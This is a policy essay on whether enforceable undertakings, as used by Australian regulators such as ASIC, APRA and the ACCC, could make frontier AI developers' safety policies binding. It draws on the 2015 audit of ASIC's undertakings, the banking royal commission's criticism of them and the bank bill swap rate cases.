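# Enforceable undertakings as a way to bind AI developers to their safety commitments

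## What an enforceable undertaking is and what it would be asked to bind

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish frontier safety policies describing which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Each developer writes its own policy, judges its own compliance and can usually change the policy without anyone else's approval.

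An enforceable undertaking is a written promise that a company, the promisor, gives to a regulator, which accepts it under a statute. A court can then enforce the promise, and the promisor needs the regulator's consent to change it. Australian regulators have accepted undertakings since 1993 from banks, retailers, employers and many other kinds of firm.

### Frontier safety policies and the Seoul commitments

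METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added new safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that passes this threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. Nine policies describe conditions for halting deployment, eight describe conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

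It makes sense for developers to revise their safety commitments, because testing methods go out of date within months. But the freedom to revise them would also let a developer raise a threshold in the same week that a model reached it.

Many of these policies follow from a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agree to publish a safety framework, define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how they will keep risks below them. In extreme cases, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories "undertake" to do these things, but the commitments are expressly voluntary and name no body that could enforce them. They also allow each company's approach to "evolve in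 the future" if the company publishes its reasons. Nobody could have taken a signatory to court for failing to publish a framework, and six of the original sixteen, among them IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, are missing from METR's list of companies with a policy.

California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires the largest developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it. An undertaking would differ because a regulator would have a say in the wording.

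### How a regulator and a company make an undertaking

The process starts with a regulator's concern about a company's conduct. Either side may then suggest an undertaking. Under *Court enforceable undertakings* (2021), the guide for companies and their lawyers from ASIC, Australia's corporate and financial conduct regulator, ASIC cannot require an undertaking and a company cannot compel ASIC to accept one. When deciding whether to accept an undertaking, ASIC considers whether the company is likely to comply, its record, and whether the undertaking would deter others. It does not usually accept one for deliberate misconduct.

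The regulator and the promisor negotiate the terms. At the ACCC, the competition and consumer regulator, staff may propose an undertaking and suggest wording, but only the Commission can accept one. Its guidelines (ACCC, 2024) require terms to be clear, unambiguous and possible to monitor. The ACCC refuses any term that denies the conduct, places obligations on the ACCC or third parties, or limits its freedom to sue later. Both regulators refuse terms that would give the promisor a defence for failing to comply.

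A frontier safety policy copied whole into an undertaking would not meet those rules. For example, xAI's risk management framework, in the passage METR reproduces, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and a court could not find that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

An undertaking takes effect once the promisor has signed the written offer and the regulator has accepted it. The regulator then publishes it. ASIC and the ACCC keep public registers, and ASIC leaves an undertaking on its register even after the promisor has fulfilled it. Either regulator may withhold commercially sensitive details, but ASIC will not keep the terms or the parties secret. Publication also helps regulators detect breaches. In its contribution to the OECD's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016), Australia reported that consumers and market participants actively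 watch promisors and quickly tell the ACCC about suspected breaches. This works for promises about prices or advertisements, but nobody outside a frontier developer can see whether it ran a test before it resumed training.

The promisor does most of the monitoring. If the regulator wants more, it can insist on an independent reviewer (ASIC's term is "independent expert"), an outside expert whom the promisor pays and who reports to the regulator on matters specified in the undertaking. The promisor usually chooses the reviewer, but ASIC must consent to the choice and to the terms of the retainer. The retainer must state that the reviewer is working for ASIC as well as for the promisor, and ASIC may see all communications between the reviewer and the promisor, including negotiations over fees. For large or complicated remedial work, or for a company with a poor history, ASIC generally appoints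 the reviewer itself and the promisor still pays. ASIC may also ask for an attestation, a signed statement by a senior officer or the board that the promisor has done the promised work.

A promisor can vary an undertaking only with the regulator's consent. ASIC generally consents only if the variation keeps to the spirit of the original, if something has frustrated compliance, or if the circumstances that led to the undertaking have materially changed. The ACCC will also consider a request from a promisor that finds a term too difficult or impractical. Both regulators publish variations, and ASIC's register shows each one beside the original so that anyone can compare them. The need for consent would be the largest single change for a safety policy. A developer could still argue that a threshold had become obsolete, but it would have to persuade a regulator before acting, whereas the Seoul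 commitments call only for a public explanation.

A regulator that believes the promisor has broken a term may go to court. In practice the ACCC generally talks to the promisor first, and court cases are rare. Alan Robertson, then a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, found that regulators had brought only a small number of cases under section 87B, which gives the ACCC its power, and the provisions modelled on it (Robertson (2015), in *Statutory undertakings*).

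### Section 18A of the Banking Act

The statutory power behind enforceable undertakings is short. One example, section 18A of the Banking Act 1959, has only four subsections. It gives the power to APRA, the prudential regulator of Australia's banks and insurers. APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking* with ANZ, a large Australian bank that promised in April 2025 to repair its risk management, reproduces the section in a schedule.

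Subsection (1) lets APRA accept a written undertaking from a person (which includes a company) in connection with a matter in which APRA has a power or function under the Act. Subsection (2) lets the promisor vary or withdraw the undertaking with APRA's consent. Under subsection (3), if APRA considers that the promisor has breached any term, APRA may apply to the Federal Court. Subsection (4) lists what the Court may do if it is satisfied that there was a breach. It may make any or all of these orders:

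- an order directing the promisor to comply with the undertaking;
- an order directing the promisor to pay the Commonwealth up to the amount of any financial benefit that it obtained and that is reasonably attributable to the breach;
- an order directing the promisor to compensate anyone who suffered loss or damage because of the breach;
- any other order that the Court considers appropriate.

Only APRA can apply to the Court under the section, so a customer or rival who spots a breach must persuade APRA to act. APRA does not have to apply, and the Court does not have to make orders if it does. The section's wording also does not make enforcement depend on the promisor's intent. Australia told the OECD that, under the ACCC's near-identical power, the regulator does not have to prove that a failure was intentional, and lack of intent is no defence.

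None of the first three orders is a fine. The payment to the Commonwealth cannot exceed what the promisor gained from the breach. When a bank overcharges its customers, its accounts show that gain. A frontier developer that released a model two weeks before finishing a promised test would also gain something, perhaps two weeks of sales, but the Court would have to decide how much of that was reasonably attributable to the unfinished test. If the developer broke its promise during training and earned nothing by it, it would owe the Commonwealth nothing. Compensation raises a similar difficulty because it requires someone to have already suffered loss, and a safety policy exists to prevent losses that have not yet happened. The order to comply would therefore be the most important of the three. A company that disobeys it is in contempt of court, which is much more serious than breaching an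 undertaking.

In Australia, the limits of these remedies influence what the ACCC does when a promisor repeats the conduct that led to the undertaking. The ACCC is more likely to start a new case for breach of the underlying statute than to sue on the undertaking, because, as Australia told the OECD, a case under the statute offers more extensive remedies. A regulator holding an AI developer to its safety policy would often lack that alternative, because the developer might not have broken any statute.

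### Two legal triggers

The threshold for accepting an undertaking differs between regulators. ASIC will not accept one unless it has reason to believe that someone has contravened legislation it administers. For APRA and the ACCC, the undertaking need only concern a matter within their powers or functions.

The difference comes more from policy than from law. Section 93AA of ASIC's governing Act, quoted in *Enforceable Undertaking* (Nehme, 2010), requires only that an undertaking be connected with "a matter in relation to which ASIC has a function or power". ASIC gives the same test on its web page *About the court enforceable undertakings register*. The stricter requirement comes from ASIC's own guide, and ASIC could relax it without Parliament amending the Act.

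The ACCC has already loosened its stated approach. In 2016 Australia told the OECD that the ACCC would generally seek an undertaking only when it believed a breach had occurred or was likely to have occurred. The 2024 guidelines allow an undertaking to address "compliance concerns" even where the conduct is probably not a breach. The Law Council of Australia's *Update to ACCC's guidelines outlining the approach to court enforceable undertakings* (2024) describes this as a clarification that the law does not require the ACCC to be satisfied that a breach occurred. The ACCC's practice may be changing more slowly than its policy, since its template still has the company admit that its conduct contravened the law or was likely to have done so.

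ANZ's undertaking is an example of the wider trigger. APRA relied on its function of encouraging banks to follow sound practices, which include conducting a bank's affairs "with integrity, prudence and professional skill". ANZ acknowledged persistent weaknesses in its risk management and risk culture. It did not admit a contravention, and APRA did not allege one in the undertaking.

APRA's approach is the closer precedent for AI. A developer that weakens its safety policy, or quietly skips a test the policy describes, may well be acting lawfully. A regulator with ASIC's policy would have to wait until the developer appeared to have broken a law, whereas one with APRA's approach could act on a concern about the developer's practices, if a legislature had given it a function broad enough to cover them.

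### What an undertaking is not

ASIC's *Court enforceable undertakings register* describes an undertaking as "a legal agreement", but an undertaking differs from a contract, in which each side normally gives something and either side can sue. Only the party giving the undertaking makes promises, and the regulator's right to go to court comes from the statute.

A voluntary pledge, such as the Seoul commitments, may contain the same words as an undertaking, but no statute makes it enforceable. Australian regulators use pledges too. The ACCC, for example, settles some matters through administrative resolutions, which are usually an exchange of letters and which no court can enforce.

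A company must offer an undertaking itself, unlike a licence condition, which a regulator imposes. Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, therefore classes licence conditions and banning orders as administrative action, and undertakings as negotiated outcomes. A regulator also can't impose a licence condition on a company without a licence, and frontier developers do not generally hold one for training models.

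Like an undertaking, a consent order in the United States begins with a company's agreement. The agency or a court then turns the agreed terms into an order, so a company that breaches them is already violating an order and may face civil penalties. In Australia, the regulator has to obtain an order after the company breaches its undertaking.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend a criminal charge while the company carries out agreed terms, and they can revive the charge if it does not. UNSW's research page *Enforceable Undertakings* likens undertakings to these agreements because ASIC, too, can settle without starting a court case. But an undertaking involves no suspended charge, and ASIC does not usually accept an undertaking instead of sending evidence to the criminal prosecutor.

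### Where the idea came from

Enforceable undertakings began in Australia as a way to make a regulator's agreements with firms binding. Until 1993, the competition regulator often dropped tough enforcement action when a firm agreed to change its conduct, but it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce those agreements. Nehme recounts that two committees of inquiry, Griffith and Cooney, recommended a statutory power to accept binding ones. Parliament passed section 87B of the Trade Practices Act in 1992, and the following year the regulator, now the ACCC, became the first to use such a power. ASIC gained its version in 1998.

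The instrument spread quickly. According to figures Australia gave the OECD, the ACCC accepted 382 undertakings in consumer protection matters alone between July 2004 and March 2016. A later study by Nehme compares the practice of 18 federal and state regulators and notes that the United Kingdom and New Zealand have adopted the instrument. It also reports heavy criticism in Australia over a lack of accountability and openness.

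*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982), published before the statute, sets out a theory that fits enforceable undertakings. It starts from the observation that governments cannot afford to inspect everything. In 1968 an association of American securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members, and in 1969 the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. At one Australian drug factory, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning.

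Company inspectors also knew more about the products and were better placed to notice a cover-up. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, a test that a government inspector had no legal authority to run. A frontier developer has the same advantage over any outside body, since its staff know the model and can test it at every stage of training.

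Braithwaite argued that companies might be more capable than the government of regulating their conduct, but not necessarily more willing, and that management would commonly ignore a compliance team whose advice cost real money. He therefore proposed enforced self-regulation, in which the government would compel each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. After citizens' groups had a chance to comment, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would pay for its own inspection unit, whose head would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled the unit and would commit a crime by keeping quiet. Breaking the approved rules would also be punishable by law.

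Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, made this part of a wider scheme. A responsive regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures when a firm does not cooperate and eases off when it does. They picture these measures as a pyramid, with mild, frequent ones at the base and severe, rare ones at the top. Enforced self-regulation belongs in the middle, between trusting firms and writing detailed rules for them. They argue that the more severe the sanctions a regulator can escalate to, the less often it will need to escalate. Undertakings have a similar place in ASIC's practice. The ANAO describes a graduated approach in which ASIC uses them for less serious misconduct and keeps heavier sanctions for the rest.

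The claimed advantages suit frontier AI rather well. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that rules written for one firm can be simpler and more specific than rules for a whole industry, and that a regulator can revise them faster because it need not worry about setting a precedent for other firms. They add that a firm can try new methods of control, though they concede that some will turn out worse than the old ones. A statute that fixed the tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023 would already be obsolete, while a developer's own policy can name the tests it uses now.

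An undertaking delivers only part of Braithwaite's model. He wanted the government to compel companies to write rules, and the legislature to set minimum standards the rules had to meet before an agency could approve them. Section 18A provides for neither. The regulator and the company agree on how strict the promises will be, and a developer that dislikes the regulator's terms can decline to sign.

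## How well undertakings to the Australian corporate regulator were monitored and kept

The best evidence on whether promisors keep their undertakings to ASIC comes from one audit. In June 2014 a committee of the Australian Senate finished an inquiry into ASIC's performance and asked the Auditor-General to examine the regulator's use of undertakings. Some people who wrote to the committee suspected ASIC had been "soft on the big end of town". The committee worried that undertakings might deter other firms less if those firms believed ASIC would not monitor compliance effectively. The Auditor-General's office, the ANAO, reported in June 2015.

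### What the auditors examined

The auditors examined all 53 undertakings that ASIC accepted between January 2012 and June 2014. Individuals gave 31 of these, small companies 13 and large companies 10, with one counted twice because it came from both individuals and small companies. Financial services accounted for 22, consumer credit for 13, and auditors and liquidators for 13. Most of the people and companies that gave them were therefore far smaller than a frontier AI developer.

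For each undertaking, the auditors read ASIC's emails, memos and file notes. They searched its company and licensing registers and complaints system, and checked public websites for promised corrections. They also interviewed ASIC staff and consulted consumer groups, professional bodies and independent reviewers. They did not investigate those who gave the undertakings, so they would have missed any breach that ASIC had not heard about and that left no public trace.

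ASIC's files on seven undertakings contained little or nothing about why an undertaking was the right remedy, so ASIC executives had to write statements explaining this to the auditors. Three undertakings contained drafting errors, one of which affected enforceability. The auditors found no case that supported the Senate committee's main suspicion, that ASIC treated promisors differently because of their size.

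### How closely ASIC watched

Of the 53 undertakings, 38 had at least one term that helped ASIC monitor compliance. Twelve of the other 15 consisted mainly of promises to stop doing something, such as giving financial advice. The remaining three required the promisor to complete tasks, such as sending corrective notices to customers, but not to report that it had done so.

Even the 38 had gaps. Thirteen undertakings required an individual to take professional courses, but only seven of those required proof. Only six undertakings required the promisor to tell ASIC if it failed to comply. A standard clause in 50 of the 53 let ASIC demand relevant documents, but this depended on ASIC deciding to ask. The ANAO suggested that every promise to do something should come with a duty to report back and prove it had been done.

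The auditors first decided how much monitoring each undertaking needed, from a little for a promise to correct one misleading advertisement to a lot for a complicated scheme to repay customers. They then compared this with the monitoring recorded in ASIC's files, and found it adequate for 44 of the 53 undertakings, or 83 per cent. ASIC did better with undertakings that needed moderate or high attention, adequately monitoring 20 of 22, compared with 24 of the 31 that needed only basic attention. The auditors found no evidence that ASIC had monitored the other seven of those 31 at all.

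In six of the nine poorly monitored undertakings, the main promise was that an individual would stop providing financial services for a period. The ASIC team responsible for financial advisers had no records to show that it was checking whether they kept this promise. ASIC's auditing team did better with a very similar promise. It had made one member of staff responsible for all seven undertakings that barred people from company audits. This suggests that ASIC could have monitored the advisers too if it had given someone the job.

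ASIC relied on the promisor for most of its monitoring. It communicated with the promisor in 32 cases and received documents due under the undertaking in 27. It searched databases in eight cases and asked a third party, such as a charity that was owed a payment, in seven.

### Which promises were broken

The auditors found four undertakings in which the promisor had failed to meet an obligation. ASIC already knew about all four and did not go to court over any of them.

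Two of the four promisors were individuals who had not completed the professional courses they promised to take. Both told ASIC that they were unemployed, and one could not afford the fees. ASIC did not insist that they complete the courses. The third was a company whose officers had not completed their training because the company and ASIC had understood the requirement differently. ASIC made the company finish the training promptly and had the independent reviewer write a supplementary report.

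The fourth promisor had agreed not to take part in managing any company but apparently did. ASIC learned of this from a member of the public. It questioned the promisor and others, and concluded that the promisor had breached the undertaking but that it had too little evidence to prove this. It also thought the risk to the public was limited, so it sent a letter reminding the promisor of the obligation.

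In seven more undertakings, the promisor missed a deadline. The ANAO does not describe ASIC's response to each, but ASIC's files show that it chased nine promisors for late or deficient work. In one case, a liquidator had promised to give up his registration. He applied to cancel it on time, but ASIC could not process the application while he had unfinished insolvency cases. ASIC staff set up alerts to track those cases, reminded him of his obligations and helped where they could until he finished them, which was after the original deadline.

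The breach rate was 8 per cent (4 of 53 undertakings) counting only unmet obligations, and 21 per cent (11 of 53) counting missed deadlines as well. The auditors also checked the more common promises one by one, assessing only those that were in force in mid-November 2014 and for which information was available.

| Promise | Undertakings containing it | Assessed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide an independent reviewer's report | 30 | 20 | 0 |
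| Provide a plan for acting on the reviewer's recommendations | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Certify that the recommendations are in place | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Stop providing financial services or credit | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Stop acting as a registered liquidator or auditor | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Take no part in managing a company | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Complete professional education (individuals) | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Have company officers complete education | 5 | 5 | 1 |
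| Cancel a professional registration | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pay a not-for-profit organisation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Compensate customers or send them corrections | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Added together, these rows contain 128 promises. The auditors could assess 94 of them and found four broken, or 4 per cent.

### Why the true breach rate is probably higher

Some of the zeros in the table are much better evidence than others, because some promises are easier to check. A charity can confirm that it received a payment, a public register shows whether someone is still a registered auditor, and ASIC can tell whether it has received an independent reviewer's report. Promisors seem to have kept promises of this kind.

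The 26 promises to stop practising are harder to check. The ANAO acknowledged that if a banned adviser took a job with another financial firm, ASIC would be unlikely to find out unless somebody complained. Until then, the adviser would appear in the table as having kept the promise. Most of the undertakings that ASIC had monitored poorly were also of this kind, so the lack of known breaches may partly reflect a lack of checking. The ANAO said only that ASIC had no information that these promises had been broken.

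Another 34 promises were not assessed, either because the work was not yet due or because nobody had the information to judge it. The newest undertaking was just over five months old at the auditors' cut-off date, and some undertakings contained obligations that would run for years. There may therefore have been more breaches than the four known.

ASIC did handle complaints well. The auditors found 19 complaints about the 53 undertakings. Fourteen raised a possible breach or contained other information useful for monitoring, and ASIC's complaints staff passed ten of those to the team responsible. The auditors thought it reasonable not to pass on the other four, two of which contained only information the team already had.

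But complaints depend on someone seeing the breach. A client can notice that a banned adviser is back at work. If a frontier developer trained a model past a capability threshold without the safeguards it had promised, the person most likely to complain would be an employee, who might lose their job for it. An undertaking that relied on complaints would need to protect employees who complain.

### What the independent reviewers checked

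Thirty of the 53 undertakings required an independent reviewer, but only two asked the reviewer to check whether the promisor was keeping the undertaking. Fifteen reviewers had to check the promisor's advice or services against the law, and another twelve had to assess its compliance systems. A favourable report from most of these reviewers would not have shown that the promisor had kept all its promises. An undertaking about AI safety could have the same weakness. A reviewer hired to assess whether a developer's testing procedures were sound might approve them without noticing that the developer had skipped a test.

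ASIC also had less control over the choice of reviewer than its current guide gives it. Thirteen of the 30 undertakings lacked a term for ASIC to approve the reviewer, a term for it to approve the reviewer's terms of reference, or both. By the time of the audit, ASIC had approved a reviewer under 15 undertakings, and its files showed that it had considered the person's suitability for ten of these. In four of the ten, ASIC had rejected the promisor's first nominee. It thought two nominees were too close to the promisor and a third lacked the necessary qualifications and experience. The fourth had written poor reports and appeared to have a conflict of interest.

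Four in ten is a high rate of rejection, although ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. It suggests that promisors often propose someone unsuitable and that a regulator needs to check before it consents. Finding someone suitable may be harder in frontier AI, because few people outside the developers know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and some of those who do may work for the developers as contractors.

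The auditors also read 35 reviewers' reports from 20 of the undertakings. They considered 31 of these sufficiently or very comprehensive. Of the 29 that made recommendations, all but two offered practical ways to fix the problems. ASIC had required every review because of concerns about the promisor, so the auditors expected sceptical reviewers to find at least some faults. Eighteen reports, or 52 per cent by the ANAO's rounding, had mixed or negative findings about the promisor. Ten found major problems alongside generally good conduct, and eight were mostly or wholly negative.

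These figures are evidence against the worry that a reviewer paid by the promisor will approve whatever the promisor does. They can't show how many problems the reviewers missed, because the auditors did not repeat the reviewers' work.

ASIC followed up seven of the eight negative reports and was waiting for a statement from the promisor before following up the last. Its files showed that it had assessed the reports under 15 of the 20 undertakings. ASIC has enforcement teams, which investigate misconduct and often negotiate undertakings, and stakeholder teams, which supervise particular industries. The stakeholder teams had assessed reports under 14 of their 16 undertakings, compared with one of four for the enforcement teams. One enforcement team also missed shortcomings that the auditors found in a report. Under ASIC's own manual, undertakings with continuing obligations should pass to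 a stakeholder team, but eight had stayed with the enforcement teams.

Some evidence suggested that the reviews improved compliance. Eight undertakings had produced more than one report, and in five of these the later reports found better compliance than the first. The other three promisors had good reports from the start. One licensed financial firm began to report its own past breaches to ASIC after its review. But ASIC kept receiving regular complaints about the franchisees of one company that had given an undertaking. None of this shows what would have happened without an undertaking. ASIC was not trying to find out, and the ANAO criticised it for having no measure of whether undertakings worked.

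### What close monitoring took at Macquarie Equities

ASIC's undertaking with Macquarie Equities, a financial advice business, shows how much work thorough monitoring can involve. ASIC had found recurring compliance failures among the company's advisers and in the company's supervision of them. The undertaking ran from January 2013 to January 2015, and ASIC dedicated the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff to it.

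Those staff held meetings and calls with the company and the independent reviewer, often several times a week. They read the reviewer's confidential reports and sometimes asked for extra tests. Macquarie Equities had to identify advisers with poor compliance and review their files, and it planned to use risk indicators to select the advisers. ASIC compared the indicators with what it knew of the rest of the industry and persuaded the company to add some and change others. By the time of the audit, ASIC was investigating several former advisers as a result of the reviews.

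ASIC also spent months discussing how the company would compensate its clients. Macquarie Equities agreed to hire a professional services firm to oversee the process, which the undertaking did not require. It also offered every client whose file it reviewed A$5,000 for independent advice on the review, having first planned to offer this only to clients who were due compensation. ASIC got these improvements because its staff were involved while the company was still designing the work, instead of waiting for a final report.

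If ASIC kept this level of staffing for the full two years, it spent about four and a half years of staff time on one company, not counting the time of the independent reviewer and the company's own staff. ASIC could not say how this compared with other undertakings because it did not record what they cost. To monitor all twelve companies with a frontier safety policy as closely, a regulator would need about 28 full-time staff who understand model training and evaluation well enough to challenge the developers' choices, as ASIC's staff challenged the risk indicators.

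### Compliance reports and court cases since the audit

As the audit was finishing, ASIC changed its policy and said it would publicly report whether promisors had complied with undertakings accepted from 9 March 2015. The policy excludes promises to refrain from particular conduct unless ASIC learns of a breach, so it does little about the promises the auditors found hardest to check.

Compliance reports do now appear on ASIC's register. Of the 20 undertakings listed for 2018, 15 have a final compliance report, two have only some other compliance report and three have none. There are fewer undertakings to study from later years, as ASIC accepted between one and six a year from 2019 to 2025. The number began to fall while a royal commission into banking was questioning ASIC's reliance on undertakings.

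The published reports contain little about why ASIC was satisfied. Ramsay and Upadhyaya's *Compliance Programs Introduced in Response to Enforcement* found that 42 per cent of the undertakings ASIC accepted from 2016 to 2020 required the promisor to introduce or amend a compliance program, a set of internal procedures for keeping within the law. Nearly all of these also required an independent reviewer, but ASIC never published a reviewer's full report and only occasionally published a summary. ASIC's own compliance reports were not detailed enough for an outsider to see why a program was adequate.

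Ramsay and Upadhyaya also found that just under half of the undertakings with a compliance program did not specify what the program had to contain. They required only that it be good enough to comply with certain legislation, ASIC guidance or contracts. An outsider could hardly detect a breach of such a term. By contrast, every compliance program that a court ordered at ASIC's request had substantive requirements. For example, after Westpac, a large bank, manipulated a benchmark interest rate, the court required explicit trading policies, staff training and an information barrier between two of the bank's divisions. ASIC and the promisors therefore chose to leave the undertakings vague.

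*An empirical analysis of the use of enforceable undertakings*, a working paper from Melbourne Law School, covers 414 undertakings that ASIC accepted between July 1998 and December 2015. It profiles the people and companies that gave them, classifies the misconduct involved and offers the first systematic analysis of what they promised to do about it. The dataset would be a good starting point for measuring compliance, but the paper does not give a breach rate.

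There appears to be no count of breaches later than the ANAO's. The ANAO had recommended that ASIC periodically assess how effective its undertakings were. ASIC released a study in 2018, but the study measured whether undertakings deterred other firms. The register has hundreds of entries but does not give a total for breaches.

Court cases over broken undertakings are rare. One involved an unregistered investment scheme for a property development in Newcastle, north of Sydney. In 2008 the companies and directors behind the scheme undertook to tell investors about ASIC's concerns and to refund anyone who wanted their money back. According to Money Management, a trade publication for financial advisers, they kept only some of these promises and did not make the refunds as agreed, so ASIC took the companies to the Supreme Court of New South Wales. Promises to compensate customers are therefore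 sometimes broken, although the auditors found no such breaches.

The other case concerned Jenan Thorne, an accountant on Queensland's Gold Coast. In February 2019 she undertook not to provide financial services for three years. She also promised to send information about the undertaking, including ASIC's media release, to every client she had personally advised while working under another firm's licence. She was to tell ASIC in writing whether she had done so. In November 2020 ASIC (2021) went to court, alleging that she had taken deliberate steps to avoid complying. *Money Management* called the court action an "unusual step".

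In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Thorne* (2021), Thorne agreed to comply with her undertaking once ASIC had filed the case. The Federal Court of Australia gave her five business days to write to 103 listed clients, all self-managed pension funds, and 20 to send ASIC proof. She also had to pay A$16,529.78 towards ASIC's costs, but the court imposed no penalty for the breach.

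The threat of a court order worked, but the order came 25 months after Thorne gave the undertaking. Her former clients could still use the letter when it arrived. If a frontier developer had promised to test a model before releasing it, an order two years later to run the test would be almost useless.

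## The banking royal commission's case against undertakings, and the reply

The 2015 audit found that promisors had kept most of the promises that could be checked. The larger complaint from ASIC's critics was that it accepted undertakings from large firms it should have taken to court. An Australian Senate committee raised this in 2014, and a royal commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) pressed it much harder in 2018 and 2019.

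### What the Senate committee heard

Several witnesses thought ASIC asked for too little. In December 2011 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's four major banks, sent customers messages asking them to consent to keep receiving offers of higher credit card limits. A new law was about to ban such offers to customers who had not consented. About 96,000 agreed. ASIC considered the messages misleading, partly because they created a false sense of urgency, and the bank undertook not to use the consents, to correct any misleading impression and to give ASIC documents on request. According to *ASIC's enforcement decisions*, a chapter of the Australian parliamentary committee's report, the academics Justin O'Brien and George Gilligan objected that the undertaking only stopped the bank from benefiting from the consents it had obtained.

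Other witnesses could not tell what firms had done wrong. Lee White of the Institute of Chartered Accountants said that undertakings had lacked an admission of wrongdoing and left the business community asking, "What's all that about?" Anne Lampe, a former media adviser at ASIC, said that lawyers fought over terms for months in secret, and that the public seldom learned afterwards how many investors had suffered or whether the firm had kept its promises.

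The committee also examined an undertaking from Commonwealth Financial Planning, Commonwealth Bank's advice business. The independent reviewer was PricewaterhouseCoopers, which also audited the bank. ASIC could have vetoed the choice but did not. One ASIC official told the committee it was hard to find a major firm that did no other work for a bank of that size. Another suspected that ASIC would act differently now.

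ASIC had also worried about the cost to the bank. Many client files were missing or inadequate, which made it hard to work out what clients had lost. A law firm acting for 30 or 40 of them had spent an average of about A$35,000 on each file. The committee's chair asked why ASIC had been satisfied with a less thorough process for the 7,000 clients under review. The official replied that reviewing all their files as the law firm had would cost a few hundred million dollars, and the chair answered that this was the shareholders' concern, not ASIC's. A regulator negotiating with a frontier developer would face similar pressure, because each extra test it asked for could delay a release.

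Academics from the University of Adelaide found a weakness in the statute. The orders a court can make for a broken undertaking do not punish the original misconduct, so a firm that gives an undertaking and then breaks it may end up better off than one that ASIC sued at the start.

ASIC completed 76 civil proceedings in 2006–07 but only 15 in 2012–13, when it accepted 20 undertakings. The committee saw "little evidence" that large companies feared being sued. It still called undertakings a legitimate tool, and the slowness and cost of litigation help to explain why. Civil cases in 2012–13 took an average of 24.8 months from filing to decision, up from 16.6 two years earlier. Litigation over Storm Financial, a collapsed advice firm, cost ASIC A$50 million.

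The committee asked ASIC to require stronger terms, clearer acknowledgements of misconduct and, by default, an independent reviewer. It also wanted public progress reports, a code of conduct for reviewers and more willingness to enforce undertakings in court.

### Hayne's argument

Kenneth Hayne, a retired judge of Australia's High Court, led the royal commission into banking and financial services. His argument, which he first made in the Financial Services Royal Commission's *Interim Report* (2018), has four steps:

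1. Laws carry penalties because society expects people to obey them. Deterring misconduct therefore takes public denunciation and punishment.
2. Undertakings did not denounce the misconduct. The banks acknowledged only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns" about it.
3. Undertakings did not punish the misconduct either. Some required a payment for the benefit of the community, but the amounts were small for a large bank.
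4. ASIC should therefore not begin by asking how to resolve a matter by agreement. It should ask whether it can prove a contravention and, if so, why it would not be in the public interest to seek a penalty.

In the passage that Money Management quotes, Hayne wrote that little usually happened beyond an apology, a slow program of repayments and "protracted negotiation" with ASIC.

The interim report supported this with counts of ASIC's enforcement actions over about ten years to 2018. ASIC had brought 10 civil proceedings against the major banks, issued them 45 infringement notices and accepted 13 undertakings from them, according to Digital Finance Analytics' *ASIC concedes it doesn’t know how to deter misconduct*. An infringement notice carries a small penalty that a firm can pay without admitting anything, and payment prevents ASIC from suing over the same conduct. The notices totalled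 under A$1.3 million, an average of less than A$29,000 each, according to Michael West Media, which quotes the interim report at length. ASIC also gave evidence to the commission that it had criminally prosecuted only one licensed financial firm in a decade, according to the law firm Maddocks.

The weak admissions and small payments were partly ASIC's choice, since it could have refused to sign without better terms. The final report of the Financial Services Royal Commission (2019) recommended that ASIC start by asking whether a court should determine the consequences of a contravention, but did not ask it to give up undertakings. When deciding whether to accept one, ASIC was to consider deterrence and recognise how useful admissions are.

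Hayne's objection also depends on somebody having broken the law. If a frontier developer lawfully drops a test from its safety policy, a court has no breach to punish, so a regulator gives up nothing by accepting a binding promise to restore the test. The objection would apply in full to a developer that had broken a statute such as California's Senate Bill 53.

### The bank bill swap rate

The undertakings over the bank bill swap rate are a good test of Hayne's argument, because ASIC resolved some of the cases by agreement alone and took others to court. The rate is a benchmark that helps determine payments on Australian loans and derivatives. Banks submitted figures used to set it, and a bank that held derivatives could profit by pushing it up or down.

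In July 2012 the Swiss bank UBS told ASIC it had found evidence of attempts to influence its benchmark submissions to suit its derivatives positions. ASIC accepted an undertaking from UBS in December 2013. According to Private Banker International, the undertaking concerned "potential misconduct" and set requirements for UBS's role in setting Australian benchmarks. UBS had already left the panel of banks that submitted figures. BNP Paribas and the Royal Bank of Scotland gave undertakings in 2014. Together, the three banks contributed A$3.6 million to financial literacy projects (ASIC 2017).

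A former enforcement adviser at ASIC told the Senate committee that UBS's share, A$1 million, was very small compared with the wrongdoing. He added that ASIC's own guidelines ruled out undertakings for serious misconduct affecting the market. In ASIC's defence, UBS had reported itself, and the regulator's published criteria for choosing a remedy include how ASIC learned of a breach and how much the firm cooperated.

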